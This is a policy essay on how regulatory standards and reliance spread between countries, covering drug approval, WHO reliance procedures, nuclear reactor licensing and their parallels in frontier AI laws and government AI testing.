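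The science behind these standards came from several countries. In the 1950s, Canadian government researchers found that the time a tablet took to break up in a laboratory did little to predict how well people absorbed it. In 1971, a Finnish team reported that patients absorbed two brands of the heart drug digoxin at significantly different rates. Such differences are dangerous because an effective dose of digoxin is close to a toxic one.

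Canada also supplied a numerical standard for generic drugs. In the early 1970s its regulator accepted a generic if the body absorbed between 80% and 120% as much of it as of a reference product, usually the original brand. Researchers estimate absorption by measuring the drug's concentration in the blood over several hours and calculating the area under the curve. Canada abandoned the fixed range in November 1973 because, for some drugs, 80% was too little to treat the patient and 120% was toxic. The FDA nonetheless later adopted a similar rule of plus or minus 20%, which Carpenter and Tobbell say owed much to Canadian regulatory writings.

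They think the FDA's rules and a 1984 American law on generic drugs probably helped this standard gain acceptance worldwide. So a number that Canada had tried and dropped seems to have spread with American backing. The FDA contributed by turning research from several countries into a requirement for companies. That is still influence, but weaker than the table alone suggests, because other countries might have drawn similar rules from the same research a few years later.

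### From copying to negotiation

By the 1980s the leading drug regulators asked for similar evidence but disagreed on details. A company might have to repeat an animal study because Japan required a longer one than the United States did. Negotiators at the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) have tried since 1990 to remove such differences. The FDA founded the council with the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and drug makers' trade associations from the three regions. The regulators of Brazil, China and South Korea joined after a reform in 2015.

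A guideline goes through five steps:

1. Experts from the regulators and the industry draft a technical document and try to reach consensus.
2. The members endorse the text, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft for comment at home, and the experts revise it.
4. The regulators adopt the final version. The industry associations have no vote at this step.
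5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

Regulators that agree on a common text can put it into effect in different ways, as they did with E6, the guideline on good clinical practice. Europe, Japan and the United States each had their own rules on how to run a trial and obtain consent from patients. Their regulators adopted a common text in May 1996. Japan turned it into a binding ministerial ordinance in March 1997. The FDA published it in May 1997 as guidance, which companies may depart from if they meet the underlying regulations in another way. The EU made good clinical practice a legal requirement in a 2001 directive and set out the principles in more detail in a 2005 directive. The regulators adopted a thorough revision of E6 in January 2025, which the EU began applying in July and the FDA published in September.

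Honig, of AstraZeneca, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that some countries had written ICH standards into law, while the FDA used them only as guidelines. The FDA can therefore agree to a standard and still make exceptions, which is harder for those countries. Honig also said that many regional groups outside Europe adopted guidelines "in spirit" but had no way to make them binding.

The FDA sometimes has to compromise with other regulators. Japan had long required trials in Japanese patients, so foreign companies had to repeat work. A 1998 guideline, E5, encouraged regulators to accept foreign trials but still let them ask for a smaller "bridging" study if ethnic differences might affect the results. This allowed American and European companies to avoid some full-scale trials in Japan.

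Countries that did not help found the ICH have had less say in it. Before a regulator can become a full member, it must put certain guidelines into practice, including E6, which the founders wrote without it. Once it is a member, it can help revise them. The drug industry has also had more influence than patients or health insurers, who had no founding seats. This arrangement probably helped the ICH agree on technical matters that cost companies money, such as duplicate studies, but it is less promising for questions on which companies and the public want different things.

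### What AI laws have borrowed from one another

AI legislation is at an earlier stage. Several governments have passed laws on the most capable models within a few years of each other, and some provisions are similar enough to trace from one law to another. The table compares the rules for developers of these models in the EU's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 (2025), South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (taking effect in January 2027).

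| | EU | California | South Korea | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, with other conditions | Above 10²⁶ |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers must monitor and respond to incidents; no fixed deadline for reporting each one | 72 hours |
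| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The thresholds are a rough way to pick out powerful models before anyone has tested them. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, although its developer could argue that the model did not pose the risks those duties address. The same model would fall below the threshold in the other three places.

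The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators defined a frontier model that year in almost the same words, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Nothing in computer science makes 10²⁶ a natural boundary, so the match is good evidence of copying. California's legislators had also used the figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

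The origin of the EU's threshold is less clear. European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden's order. They may have borrowed the idea and chosen a stricter number, but both governments were also reacting to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT and hearing from many of the same researchers. As with thalidomide, a shared shock could have produced similar rules without copying.

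South Korea seems to have drawn on both EU and American rules. Its law imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, a category that closely resembles the EU's "high-risk" AI. To identify the largest models, it uses the American computing threshold rather than the European one. Its fines are much smaller than the EU's, so a company that follows EU rules to avoid losing 3% of its turnover has much less financial reason to follow South Korea's.

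New York is the clearest case. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. Legislators agreed to amend the bill to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer with customers in both states could use one reporting process if it met New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 24-hour rule for emergencies.

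Incident reporting has older roots, including the systems through which drug companies and airlines report problems. The EU required it for AI before California did, but the deadlines and definitions differ, so California borrowed at most the general idea. The duty to publish a plan for managing severe risks came partly from AI companies. Several had written such plans voluntarily, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish them. California's law and the EU's voluntary code then built on that practice, much as drug regulators had built on research from universities and companies.

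None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier models, so a government that wanted to copy an American approval system for AI would have no federal statute to use. For now, California is the easier American model to copy. If a federal rule on incident reporting is at least as strict as California's, the state's law allows it to let developers comply with the federal rule instead.

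## Regulators that rely on another regulator's decisions

A country can copy American drug law in a single bill, but it needs chemists, statisticians and doctors to apply that law. A US National Academies review requested by the FDA cites a WHO estimate that about 100 of the organisation's 194 member states lack a regulator that can meet even basic requirements. In countries with few reviewers, registering a medicine can take two or three years in the worst cases, according to Sachdeva. Reliance lets an understaffed agency start from work that another regulator has done. Richer countries also use it, mostly to save time.

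### What happens to a drug file

WHO runs a collaborative registration procedure for medicines that a trusted regulator has already assessed. Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria drug in Zambia after a favourable review by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities* sets out what happens next:

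1. The company sends Zambia's regulator the same technical file it gave the EMA and lists any differences in the product.
2. With the EMA's agreement, the company or WHO hands over the full European assessment and the factory inspection reports, including parts that the public cannot see.
3. Zambian staff can ask the EMA to confirm that the documents are authentic. If the EMA has agreed to it, they can also ask for an explanation of its reasoning.
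4. Zambia aims to decide within 90 working days of receiving everything, and has another 30 to tell WHO and the company.

The Zambian regulator still has to check that the product is the one assessed in Europe and decide how much of that assessment to accept. It also has to agree with the company on how to manage risks and track side effects in Zambia. Some answers vary by place. For example, a tablet that keeps for two years in a European pharmacy may not last as long in a hot, humid one. Sachdeva notes that regulators never agreed on common long-term storage tests for hot climates.

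From 2015 to mid-2021 the procedure led to 59 approvals of 16 medicines in 23 countries, or fewer than three approvals per country. By the participating regulators' own account, it took about 40% less time than their fastest national procedures, though companies chose which medicines to submit. Companies complained that some agencies still repeated inspections or laboratory tests, and agencies complained of incomplete files and too few applications.

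Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened a faster route, the International Recognition Procedure, in January 2024. A company can apply once one of seven reference regulators has approved its product. The seven are those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. The company must supply every version of the reference regulator's assessment reports, with nothing redacted except personal information. It must also disclose whether any other reference regulator has refused the product. Despite its name, the procedure is reliance under WHO's definitions, because the MHRA does its own targeted assessment and can still refuse approval.

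Britain handles straightforward applications through its 60-day "Recognition A" route. It uses the slower "Recognition B" for less certain cases, including drugs with a new type of active substance, a conditional approval, or a pivotal trial that had no comparison group.

| Route | Earlier approval required | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| WHO collaborative procedure | Assessment or approval by a trusted regulator | 90 working days, plus up to 30 to report the decision |
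| Britain, Recognition A | Within the past 2 years | 60 days |
| Britain, Recognition B | Usually within the past 10 years | 110 days, plus a pause of up to 60 |
| Britain, national route | None | 210 days |

A review on a reliance route can start only after the reference regulator has finished its own. If a company waits for FDA approval and then spends six months preparing its British application, a 60-day review gives it an answer eight months after the FDA's decision. If it had applied through the national route on the day of that decision, it could have had an answer after seven months. Tasneem Fatima Keshavji, who runs the British reliance scheme, warned in Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that the scheme does not always get medicines to patients as quickly as possible.

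She also said that companies using an EMA approval could expect a quicker answer than those using an FDA one. The two agencies have the same formal status in the scheme, but British requirements are still close to the EU's, so a file prepared for the FDA is more likely to lack something Britain requires and end up on the 110-day route.

### How WHO decides whom to trust

WHO used to call the regulators it trusted "stringent regulatory authorities". The label covered members and observers of the International Council for Harmonisation, and agencies linked to a member by a binding recognition agreement. A regulator therefore qualified through its affiliations, and WHO did not have to test how well the regulator worked.

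In March 2022 WHO began replacing that label with the WHO-Listed Authority. A candidate has to meet WHO's benchmarks and then pass an evaluation of its performance, which an advisory group reviews. WHO lists each agency only for the products and functions it has assessed. Singapore's regulator, for example, had its listing extended to market surveillance in May 2024, seven months after it was first listed.

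The FDA and the European network of regulators became WHO Listed Authorities that same month, bringing the total to 36 (WHO, 2024). Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom brought it to 39 in August 2025 (WHO, 2025). Australia and Indonesia followed in December (BioSpectrum Asia, *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation*, 2025). Indonesia's listing is evidence that middle-income countries can become reference authorities too.

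The standard is looser for medical devices. In July, WHO (2026) published a transitional list of 12 device regulators, including those of the United States, China and Russia. WHO compiled it from one of its older lists and from membership of an international regulators' forum, and has not yet evaluated these agencies as it did the drug regulators. WHO states that users of the list must decide for themselves whether to rely on any of these agencies and are responsible for that decision.

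### Ten reviews or one

Reliance saves work but can spread a mistake. Suppose ten countries are considering the same drug, it has a serious defect, and a full review misses the defect one time in ten. If all ten regulators review the drug independently, the chance that they all miss the defect is one in ten billion. If nine of them accept whatever the first decides, the chance is one in ten.

Yet in both cases, an average of one country in ten approves the bad drug. Ten independent regulators with a one-in-ten error rate make one mistake between them on average. Under full reliance, all ten approve the drug one time in ten, and otherwise none do. The last column of the table adds a short check by each relying agency, with a one-in-five chance of catching a defect that the first regulator missed.

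| Invented case | Ten independent reviews | Nine accept the first | Nine rely but make a short check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country approves the bad drug | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| All ten approve it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 1.3% |
| Average number that approve it | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

Even a weak check greatly reduces the chance that every regulator makes the same mistake. It also saves staff time compared with a full review. If a full review takes 10,000 hours and a short check takes 1,000, ten full reviews take 100,000 hours, while one full review and nine checks take 19,000. The regulators could use the saved hours to inspect factories or find counterfeit medicines, which no foreign agency will do for them.

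The case for reliance is even stronger when the smaller agencies are less accurate than the agency they rely on. If nine of them each missed the defect three times in ten, independent reviews would lead to 2.8 mistaken approvals on average, compared with one under full reliance.

Ten regulators' reviews of a drug are never fully independent, because they all read much the same file from the same company. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000 and the company gave the drug to 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that none of them had it. All ten regulators could then study the results carefully and still miss the problem.

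The FDA and the EMA usually reach the same conclusion. They agreed at first decision on 91% of 107 applications between 2014 and 2016, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*. A second full review would therefore seldom have changed the outcome. But the figure doesn't measure how often both agencies were wrong, and they disagreed on about ten drugs, for which a relying country's decision could have depended on which agency it followed.

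Britain and Canada generally do not accept a foreign approval that itself relied on another regulator's decision. This guards against a chain of approvals in which only the first regulator has examined the evidence.

### Aduhelm: the same trials, two answers

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. In December the EMA's medicines committee recommended that the EU refuse it, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April.

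Both agencies had seen the same two large trials. Biogen had stopped them early, in 2019, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets it accept an effect on a marker such as amyloid if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA's outside advisers had found the evidence of effectiveness unconvincing, and three of them resigned over the approval. The European committee considered it unproven that clearing amyloid helped patients, and it was concerned about swelling and bleeding in some patients' brains.

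This disagreement was partly about the science of amyloid and partly about how much uncertainty to accept on behalf of people who have a fatal disease and few other treatments. Suppose two regulators agree that a drug has a 30% chance of working and would bring 10 units of benefit if it did, for an expected benefit of 3. One regulator counts the side effects as 2 units of harm and approves the drug. The other counts the same side effects as 4 units and refuses. More data might not lead them to the same decision, because they already agree on the facts.

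A country that automatically followed the FDA would have approved Aduhelm, while one that automatically followed the EMA would have rejected it. Either would have adopted the foreign agency's attitude to risk as well as its reading of the trials. Britain's current procedure gives officials more discretion. A drug like Aduhelm would go on the slower route because its FDA approval was accelerated, and the company would have to tell the MHRA about a European refusal.

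### What has happened to the FDA since 2025

An agency that relies on another regulator's decisions needs that regulator to stay competent, and the FDA has lost many of the people who do its reviews. During 2025, its drug centre shrank from 6,058 employees to 4,888 (19%), and its centre for vaccines and other biological products shrank from 1,420 to 1,122 (21%), according to the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* staffing tables. By September 2026, the agency had replaced only a small share of the staff it had lost, according to a headline in *Recon* (Craven, 2026).

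By May 2026 Makary was no longer FDA commissioner, and the lead drug and vaccine regulators were also leaving (Bloomberg Law's *FDA Swaps Top Drug and Vaccine Regulators in Staff Overhaul* (2026)).

Reviewers nonetheless met nearly all their deadlines at first, according to an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs and biological products that the agency approved in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises the analysis. This is reassuring about speed, but a foreign regulator also needs to know whether the reviews were as thorough as before, and a missed defect can take years to show up. Because the analysis covers only approved drugs, it also leaves out applications still waiting at the end of the year.

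In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The FDA has kept its place in WHO's schemes for now, and it was still on the transitional device list of July 2026. But its listing for medicines is based on an evaluation that WHO completed before the staff losses.

Several people have warned that other countries will stop trusting the FDA. Kenol and Lewis (2025), writing for a coalition that lobbies for global health research, argued that losing experienced staff could lead regulators abroad to reconsider how much they rely on the agency. They gave WHO's 59 collaborative approvals as an example of what was at stake. But 47 of those approvals relied on assessments by the EMA and the other 12 on assessments by the British regulator, so cuts at the FDA would not have affected them.

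In December 2025, Canada's health minister, Marjorie Michel, said of American health institutions, "I cannot trust them as a reliable partner" (Ritchie, 2025, *Health minister says Canada can't rely on U.S. health institutions anymore*). She said they could be reliable on some matters, but named vaccines as an area where Canada had to go its own way. Much of the dispute concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a separate agency from the FDA, which had changed its website to contradict the established finding that vaccines do not cause autism.

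Seven months later, Canada made it easier to rely on the FDA. An order that took effect in July 2026 lets Health Canada treat parts of its own review as complete if an eligible foreign regulator has already assessed a closely matching drug. Fasken's *Health Canada's New Draft Guidance on Foreign Regulatory Reliance for Certain Drugs* (2026) names the FDA among the eligible regulators. To issue the order, the health minister had to state that she had reasonable grounds to think the order was unlikely to create unacceptable risks.

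The order's omissions are weak evidence that Health Canada distrusts the FDA. The order provides for joint reviews with Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom but not with the United States. Health Canada explained beforehand that it would use an existing partnership among those countries' regulators, to which the FDA does not belong. Vaccines are missing from one of the lists, according to Smart & Biggar's *Ministerial Reliance Order permitting Health Canada to rely on decisions of foreign regulators*, but the exclusion appears to apply whichever foreign regulator approved the vaccine. For veterinary drugs against parasites, the FDA is the only foreign regulator on the list.

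European regulators can also rely on the FDA's inspections. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that since October 2025 they have been able to accept FDA inspections of factories outside the United States and postpone their own. They decide case by case. A pilot was already under way in 2023, so the change may reflect earlier plans more than confidence in today's FDA. If European inspectors postpone a visit to an Indian factory because the FDA has been there, patients in both Europe and the United States depend on one inspection by an agency that has struggled to keep its investigators.

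The FDA wants more regulators to rely on another regulator's decisions. Mark Abdoo, who leads its international policy, told regulators in May 2026 that the agency was promoting a "one-way reliance model" for countries with fewer resources (Abdoo (2026), in *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*). The FDA relies on European, Swiss and British regulators for information from factory inspections, but it makes its own approval decisions.

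So far there have been warnings, but little sign that any country has dropped the FDA as a reference for medicines. It may be too soon to tell, since changes can take months. Canada, for example, will normally consult for 75 days and then wait six months before it changes its lists. A shift could also happen without any change in the rules. A Zambian official with both American and European assessments of the same drug can start giving the European one more weight, and there will be more alternatives as WHO lists more authorities.

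### Reactors: shared work, separate licences

Nuclear regulators seldom accept each other's approvals, so a company that wants to sell one reactor design in 20 countries can expect about 20 design reviews. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Canadian and United States Regulatory Cooperation for New Nuclear Deployment* (2023) puts the cost at about $50 million per review, or $1 billion in all. The institute represents the American nuclear industry, which wants fewer reviews, and it applied American costs to every country. It complains more broadly that each regulator also asks for its own changes, so the company has to build a slightly different reactor in each country.

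Part of this duplication is justified. A safety analysis of a reactor in Ontario does not show whether the same design would survive an earthquake in Turkey or have enough cooling water there in summer. The local regulator will also have to supervise the plant for decades, and its staff learn the design by reviewing it. A drug regulator deals with hundreds of products a year and cannot study them all in depth, whereas a nuclear regulator may see one new design in a decade.

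The cost of a review also matters less for a large plant. A $50 million review adds 0.5% to the price of a $10 billion power station. It could add 50% to the price of a microreactor that costs less than $100 million to build, which helps explain why the developers of small reactors are pressing hardest for change.

Canadian and American nuclear regulators cooperate more closely than most. They agreed in 2019 to work together on advanced and small reactors, and have since published joint reports on particular technical questions. They have also worked together on the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Hitachi. Canada's regulator licensed the construction of one at Darlington, Ontario, in April 2025. A month later the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, applied to the NRC for a permit to build the same design in Tennessee. The Canadian licence could inform the American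 review but could not replace it. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes five stages of cooperation, and the highest, full reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's approval, is only an aspiration.

In September 2025 the American and British governments announced an arrangement under which each country's nuclear regulator can use the other's safety assessments to support its own. They hoped to cut licensing time for a project from three or four years to about two. Each regulator still makes its own decision, so the arrangement is what drug regulators call reliance. British officials will have to judge how much weight to give NRC assessments after the changes at that agency since 2025.

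An NRC approval can have commercial value even where it has no legal force. South Korea asked the agency to certify its APR1400 reactor, and *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Signals Positive for South Korea's New Reactor* (Finlayson 2015) reported that the manufacturer expected approval to open the way for exports to the United States and other countries. The NRC certified the design in 2019, though no American company has built one. The certificate may reassure later buyers, but South Korea made its most important foreign sale without it. The United Arab Emirates ordered four of the reactors in 2009, and its regulator drew on South Korea's own safety review.

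### Do governments rely on each other's AI tests?

The obvious candidates for reference authorities in AI are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Both test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then under earlier names, agreed to develop tests jointly. Later that year they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The companies took part voluntarily and did not need permission from either body to release the models.

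This is sharing evidence, which falls short of reliance as drug regulators practise it. Zambia's regulator uses a European assessment to make a decision that the law requires of it. Most governments have no equivalent decision to make, because their AI laws have no approval step. There is little public evidence of a government clearing or blocking a model because another country's institute had tested it. The European Commission could be the first to use foreign tests this way now that it has enforcement powers, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to help.

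A regulator that wanted to rely on such tests would first have to know that its product was the same as the one tested. Britain's drug procedure requires the same ingredients in the same quantities and the same form. An AI developer, however, can keep a model's name while changing its safeguards or the tools it can use. If an institute switches off a model's safeguards and finds that the model can break into a company's network, other governments learn how dangerous a stolen or altered copy might be, but not how well the safeguards protect the version their own citizens use.

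It would also need the full results. British drug officials refuse redacted reports, and the National Academies found that recognition agreements work only if regulators share essentially complete reports. AI test results can contain the developer's trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so a government would probably share full results only with close allies.

Finally, it would need reason to think that the testers' methods were sound. Drug regulators often build this trust through pilot projects, and AI institutes have started to do the same. In November 2024 an international network of institutes reported a first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean members, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. These subjects are fairly harmless, so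 the institutes can use them to compare methods before anyone has to share a test about weapons.

The arithmetic of the ten drug reviews also applies to testing AI. If every government used the same British test and it failed to detect a dangerous ability, they would all miss it. Testing takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, so ten full evaluations of every model would be wasteful. A sensible compromise might be one thorough evaluation and several smaller ones that use different methods.

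### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organization would certify countries and other jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met those standards, and leave national regulators to supervise individual companies.

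The proposal relies on trade for enforcement. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to it. If a country let its developers train dangerous models without supervision, its car makers could lose foreign customers for cars designed with those developers' AI. The car makers would then have a reason to lobby for better regulation at home. The proposal draws on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety.

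WHO listing resembles this plan in that WHO assesses the regulator and leaves it to judge the products, so a small international staff can influence decisions on thousands of medicines. But a drug company from a country without a listed regulator can still apply directly to the FDA or the EMA and sell its product if they approve it, whereas under the AI proposal, a careful developer could lose foreign markets because its government was lax.

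These penalties would give governments a stronger reason to improve than WHO can offer, but they would also make certification much more political. WHO could list the American, Chinese and Russian device regulators together partly because nobody has to act on the list. An AI organisation would be telling its members whether to keep trading with each of these countries, so refusing to certify any of them would start a trade dispute.

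An AI organisation would also have less evidence about the regulators it evaluated. When WHO evaluated the FDA, it could examine decades of approvals, inspections and recalls. Most AI regulators are new and have made few decisions, so for some years the organisation would mainly judge their laws and budgets.

Certificates can also go out of date. The FDA lost about a fifth of its drug reviewers and other drug centre staff within two years of being listed. An AI organisation would need to re-examine countries regularly and be willing to suspend them. If it suspended the United States for falling below the standard, other members would have to give up goods made with the help of many of the world's leading models, which few governments would want to do. An import ban would also do little about open-weight models, which never pass through customs.

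## Safety rules that travel with exported technology

When President Eisenhower promised in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, most countries had no reactor and nobody trained to regulate one. By 1962 the United States had given grants for 26 research reactors abroad and given equipment to 19 other countries, according to the NRC's history of its assistance program. Hundreds of foreign students had attended courses at American laboratories. American officials wanted friendly governments to develop nuclear energy with the United States rather than the Soviet Union, and wanted American companies to win customers before Canadian and European competitors caught up.

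Power reactors were slower to sell. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, resisted calls to develop a small one for export. He feared that American prestige would suffer if a reactor in Spain blew up because its operators lacked training. By early 1961 a joint programme with six European countries had attracted only one proposal for a power plant.

The Americans' main advantage was fuel. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for a reactor to run on so little. A light-water reactor therefore needs uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235. Britain and Canada had developed reactors that ran on natural uranium, so their customers did not need an enrichment plant. But the United States already had huge enrichment plants from its weapons programme, and it offered subsidised fuel to buyers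 of American reactors. American light-water reactors outsold foreign competitors by two to one. US officials welcomed this partly because buyers who depended on American fuel also had to accept safeguards.

As of May 2004, 357 of the world's 442 operating reactors (81%) were light-water reactors, including 50 Russian models that used the same basic concept. These figures come from Mario Bonaca's *Report on "An Overview of Differences in Nuclear Safety Regulatory Approaches"* (2004). Bonaca chaired the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, and sent the agency this comparison of regulatory approaches by H. P. Nourbakhsh, an engineer on the committee's staff.

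### Why American rules came with American reactors

A country that bought one of these reactors in the 1970s needed safety rules, and because no international rules were available, it usually adopted the supplier country's. This was also the cheapest choice, because the manufacturer had already designed the plant to satisfy American regulators and written the analysis to prove that it did. A buyer that set different requirements would have had to pay for new calculations, and perhaps new equipment, and then find people who could judge the results.

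Buyers also expected a design to be licensable in its country of origin, meaning that the supplier's own regulator would allow it to be built at home. A ministry with five nuclear engineers, for example, can't check thousands of pages of analysis, but it can refuse a reactor that the manufacturer could not sell to an American power company. The design then has to meet American rules before the ministry looks at it.

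According to Bonaca's report, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands went furthest in adopting the rules of the country that supplied the reactor. They followed NRC rules for plants designed by Westinghouse and General Electric and German rules for plants from Siemens, so a Spanish inspector could apply American rules at one site and German rules at another.

Assumptions about fuel failure show how closely safety rules could follow the reactor supplier. If a large pipe breaks, damaged fuel may release radioactive material into the containment, the strong building around the reactor. To check whether the containment is tight enough, regulators have to assume that some share of the fuel fails. American regulators assumed that all of it would fail, and German regulators assumed 10%. The table lists the assumptions in Bonaca's report alongside the origin of each country's light-water reactors in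 2004.

| Country | Fuel assumed to fail | Origin of its light-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 100% | American designs, some built by a French licensee |
| Spain | 100% | Eight American, one German |
| United Kingdom | 100% | One, adapted from an American design |
| France | 100%, with 33% proposed for its newest type | American design under licence, then increasingly French |
| Netherlands | 10% | One German |
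| Switzerland | 10% | Four American, one German |

Switzerland is the exception, because most of its reactors were American but it used the German figure. In France, the power company proposed a lower figure for the N4, a reactor that French engineers had developed themselves. French regulators were still considering the proposal in 2004.

### How one cooling rule spread

When a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency pumps must flood the core before the metal tubes that hold the fuel get hot enough to react with steam and fall apart.

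American regulators set numerical limits for this accident in 1974, in 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulation on reactor licensing. The tubes may not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of their thickness may oxidise. In Appendix K, they also prescribed how to do the calculation. Engineers had to make pessimistic assumptions to cover what nobody yet understood about such accidents. For example, if the standard estimate of decay heat was 100 megawatts, they had to use 120.

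Most countries based their criteria on the American ones, according to Bonaca's report, and most licence applications used the pessimistic method. In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations if the applicant added an allowance for uncertainty. If the old method predicted 2,150°F for a plant, only 50 degrees below the limit, a realistic calculation might give 1,700°F with an allowance of 200 degrees. The owner could then use some of the extra margin to run the reactor at higher power. Most other countries moved in the same direction. They may have been following the NRC, though they also had access to the same research.

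Germany added its own limit, requiring owners to show that no more than 10% of the fuel rods would fail, and to show it again whenever the plant loaded a new type of fuel.

The United States also learned about emergency cooling from abroad. In 1992 debris clogged the strainers that filter water for the emergency systems at Barsebäck-2, a Swedish reactor. Regulators around the world had considered that problem solved. By 2004 the owners of all 34 American reactors of the same general type had modified their strainers. Japanese owners modified none of theirs and relied on insulation that does not shed fibres, which made up more than 95% of the insulation in their plants.

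### Where buyers went their own way

France and Germany both started from American designs and then demanded more backup equipment. Engineers call each complete set of pumps, pipes and power supplies in a safety system a train. Bonaca's report lists a requirement for three trains in France and four in Germany, where owners did maintenance while the reactor was running. If, for example, any two trains can cool the core, a plant needs a third to cover a breakdown and a fourth to cover a breakdown while another train is under repair.

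West Germany also required a containment that could withstand the crash of a light fighter plane. The danger was easy to imagine because the country's air force lost nearly 300 Starfighter jets in accidents.

Even the countries that followed the NRC most closely added requirements. Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands require a comprehensive safety review every ten years, in which the owner compares an old plant with current standards. The NRC does not. It holds a plant to the terms of its licence and normally weighs costs against benefits before it demands an improvement. Most European regulators have not formally accepted this cost-benefit test, although they consider costs informally.

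A supplier's influence could also lead buyers to omit safety equipment. By 2004 most owners of European pressurised water reactors, the most common light-water type, had decided to install devices that remove hydrogen, which can explode in an accident, but owners of Westinghouse-designed plants had not. Some of these owners, in Britain, Spain and Belgium, also had no plans for filtered vents, which relieve pressure in the containment while trapping radioactive material. American owners of such reactors were not installing filtered vents either. The European buyers had apparently adopted American views about which precautions were unnecessary. Spain and Belgium called for filtered vents only after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

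### Reference plants

A country that buys its first reactor today has more guidance. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which governments generally follow when they write their own rules, according to *Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements* (Carson, 2021), a report for the nuclear industry's international association. But regulators can read the same standard differently, which helps explain why each asks for its own changes to a design. Some of these changes are not required by any written rule and depend on the views of particular inspectors.

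Buyers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a reference plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Making Use of the Reference Plant Concept for Licensing New Nuclear Units* (2019) defines one as a plant of the same or a similar design that an experienced regulator has already licensed. The buyer's regulator obtains the earlier safety evaluation and lists every difference between the two plants. It can then spend most of its time on those differences and on local conditions. The buyer's operators can also train on the supplier's simulators before their own are ready.

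Reference plants can form long chains. South Africa's Koeberg station used Tricastin in France as its reference. Tricastin's reference was two reactors at Bugey, Bugey's was Fessenheim, and Fessenheim's was Beaver Valley, a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. South Africa bought its reactors from a French company, but their design derived from one that American regulators had examined.

The method has limits. The buyer needs access to the full safety evaluation, which belongs partly to the owner of the reference plant. The reference plant may also be unfinished. China used Flamanville 3 in France as the reference for its Taishan reactors, but they started up about six years before Flamanville 3 did, so China had no operating experience from it to use.

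### Whose reactors are countries buying?

The United States has lost most of this export business. The International Energy Agency counted 52 reactors that had started construction since 2017 (*The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy*, 2025).

| Origin of design | Reactors started since 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 48% |
| Russia | 23 | 44% |
| All others | 4 | 8% |

The other four were French reactors in Britain and South Korean reactors in South Korea. None counted as American, although several of the Chinese ones are versions of Westinghouse's AP1000. China bought AP1000 reactors in 2007, together with the technology to make its own. Ontario has since begun building the American-designed BWRX-300.

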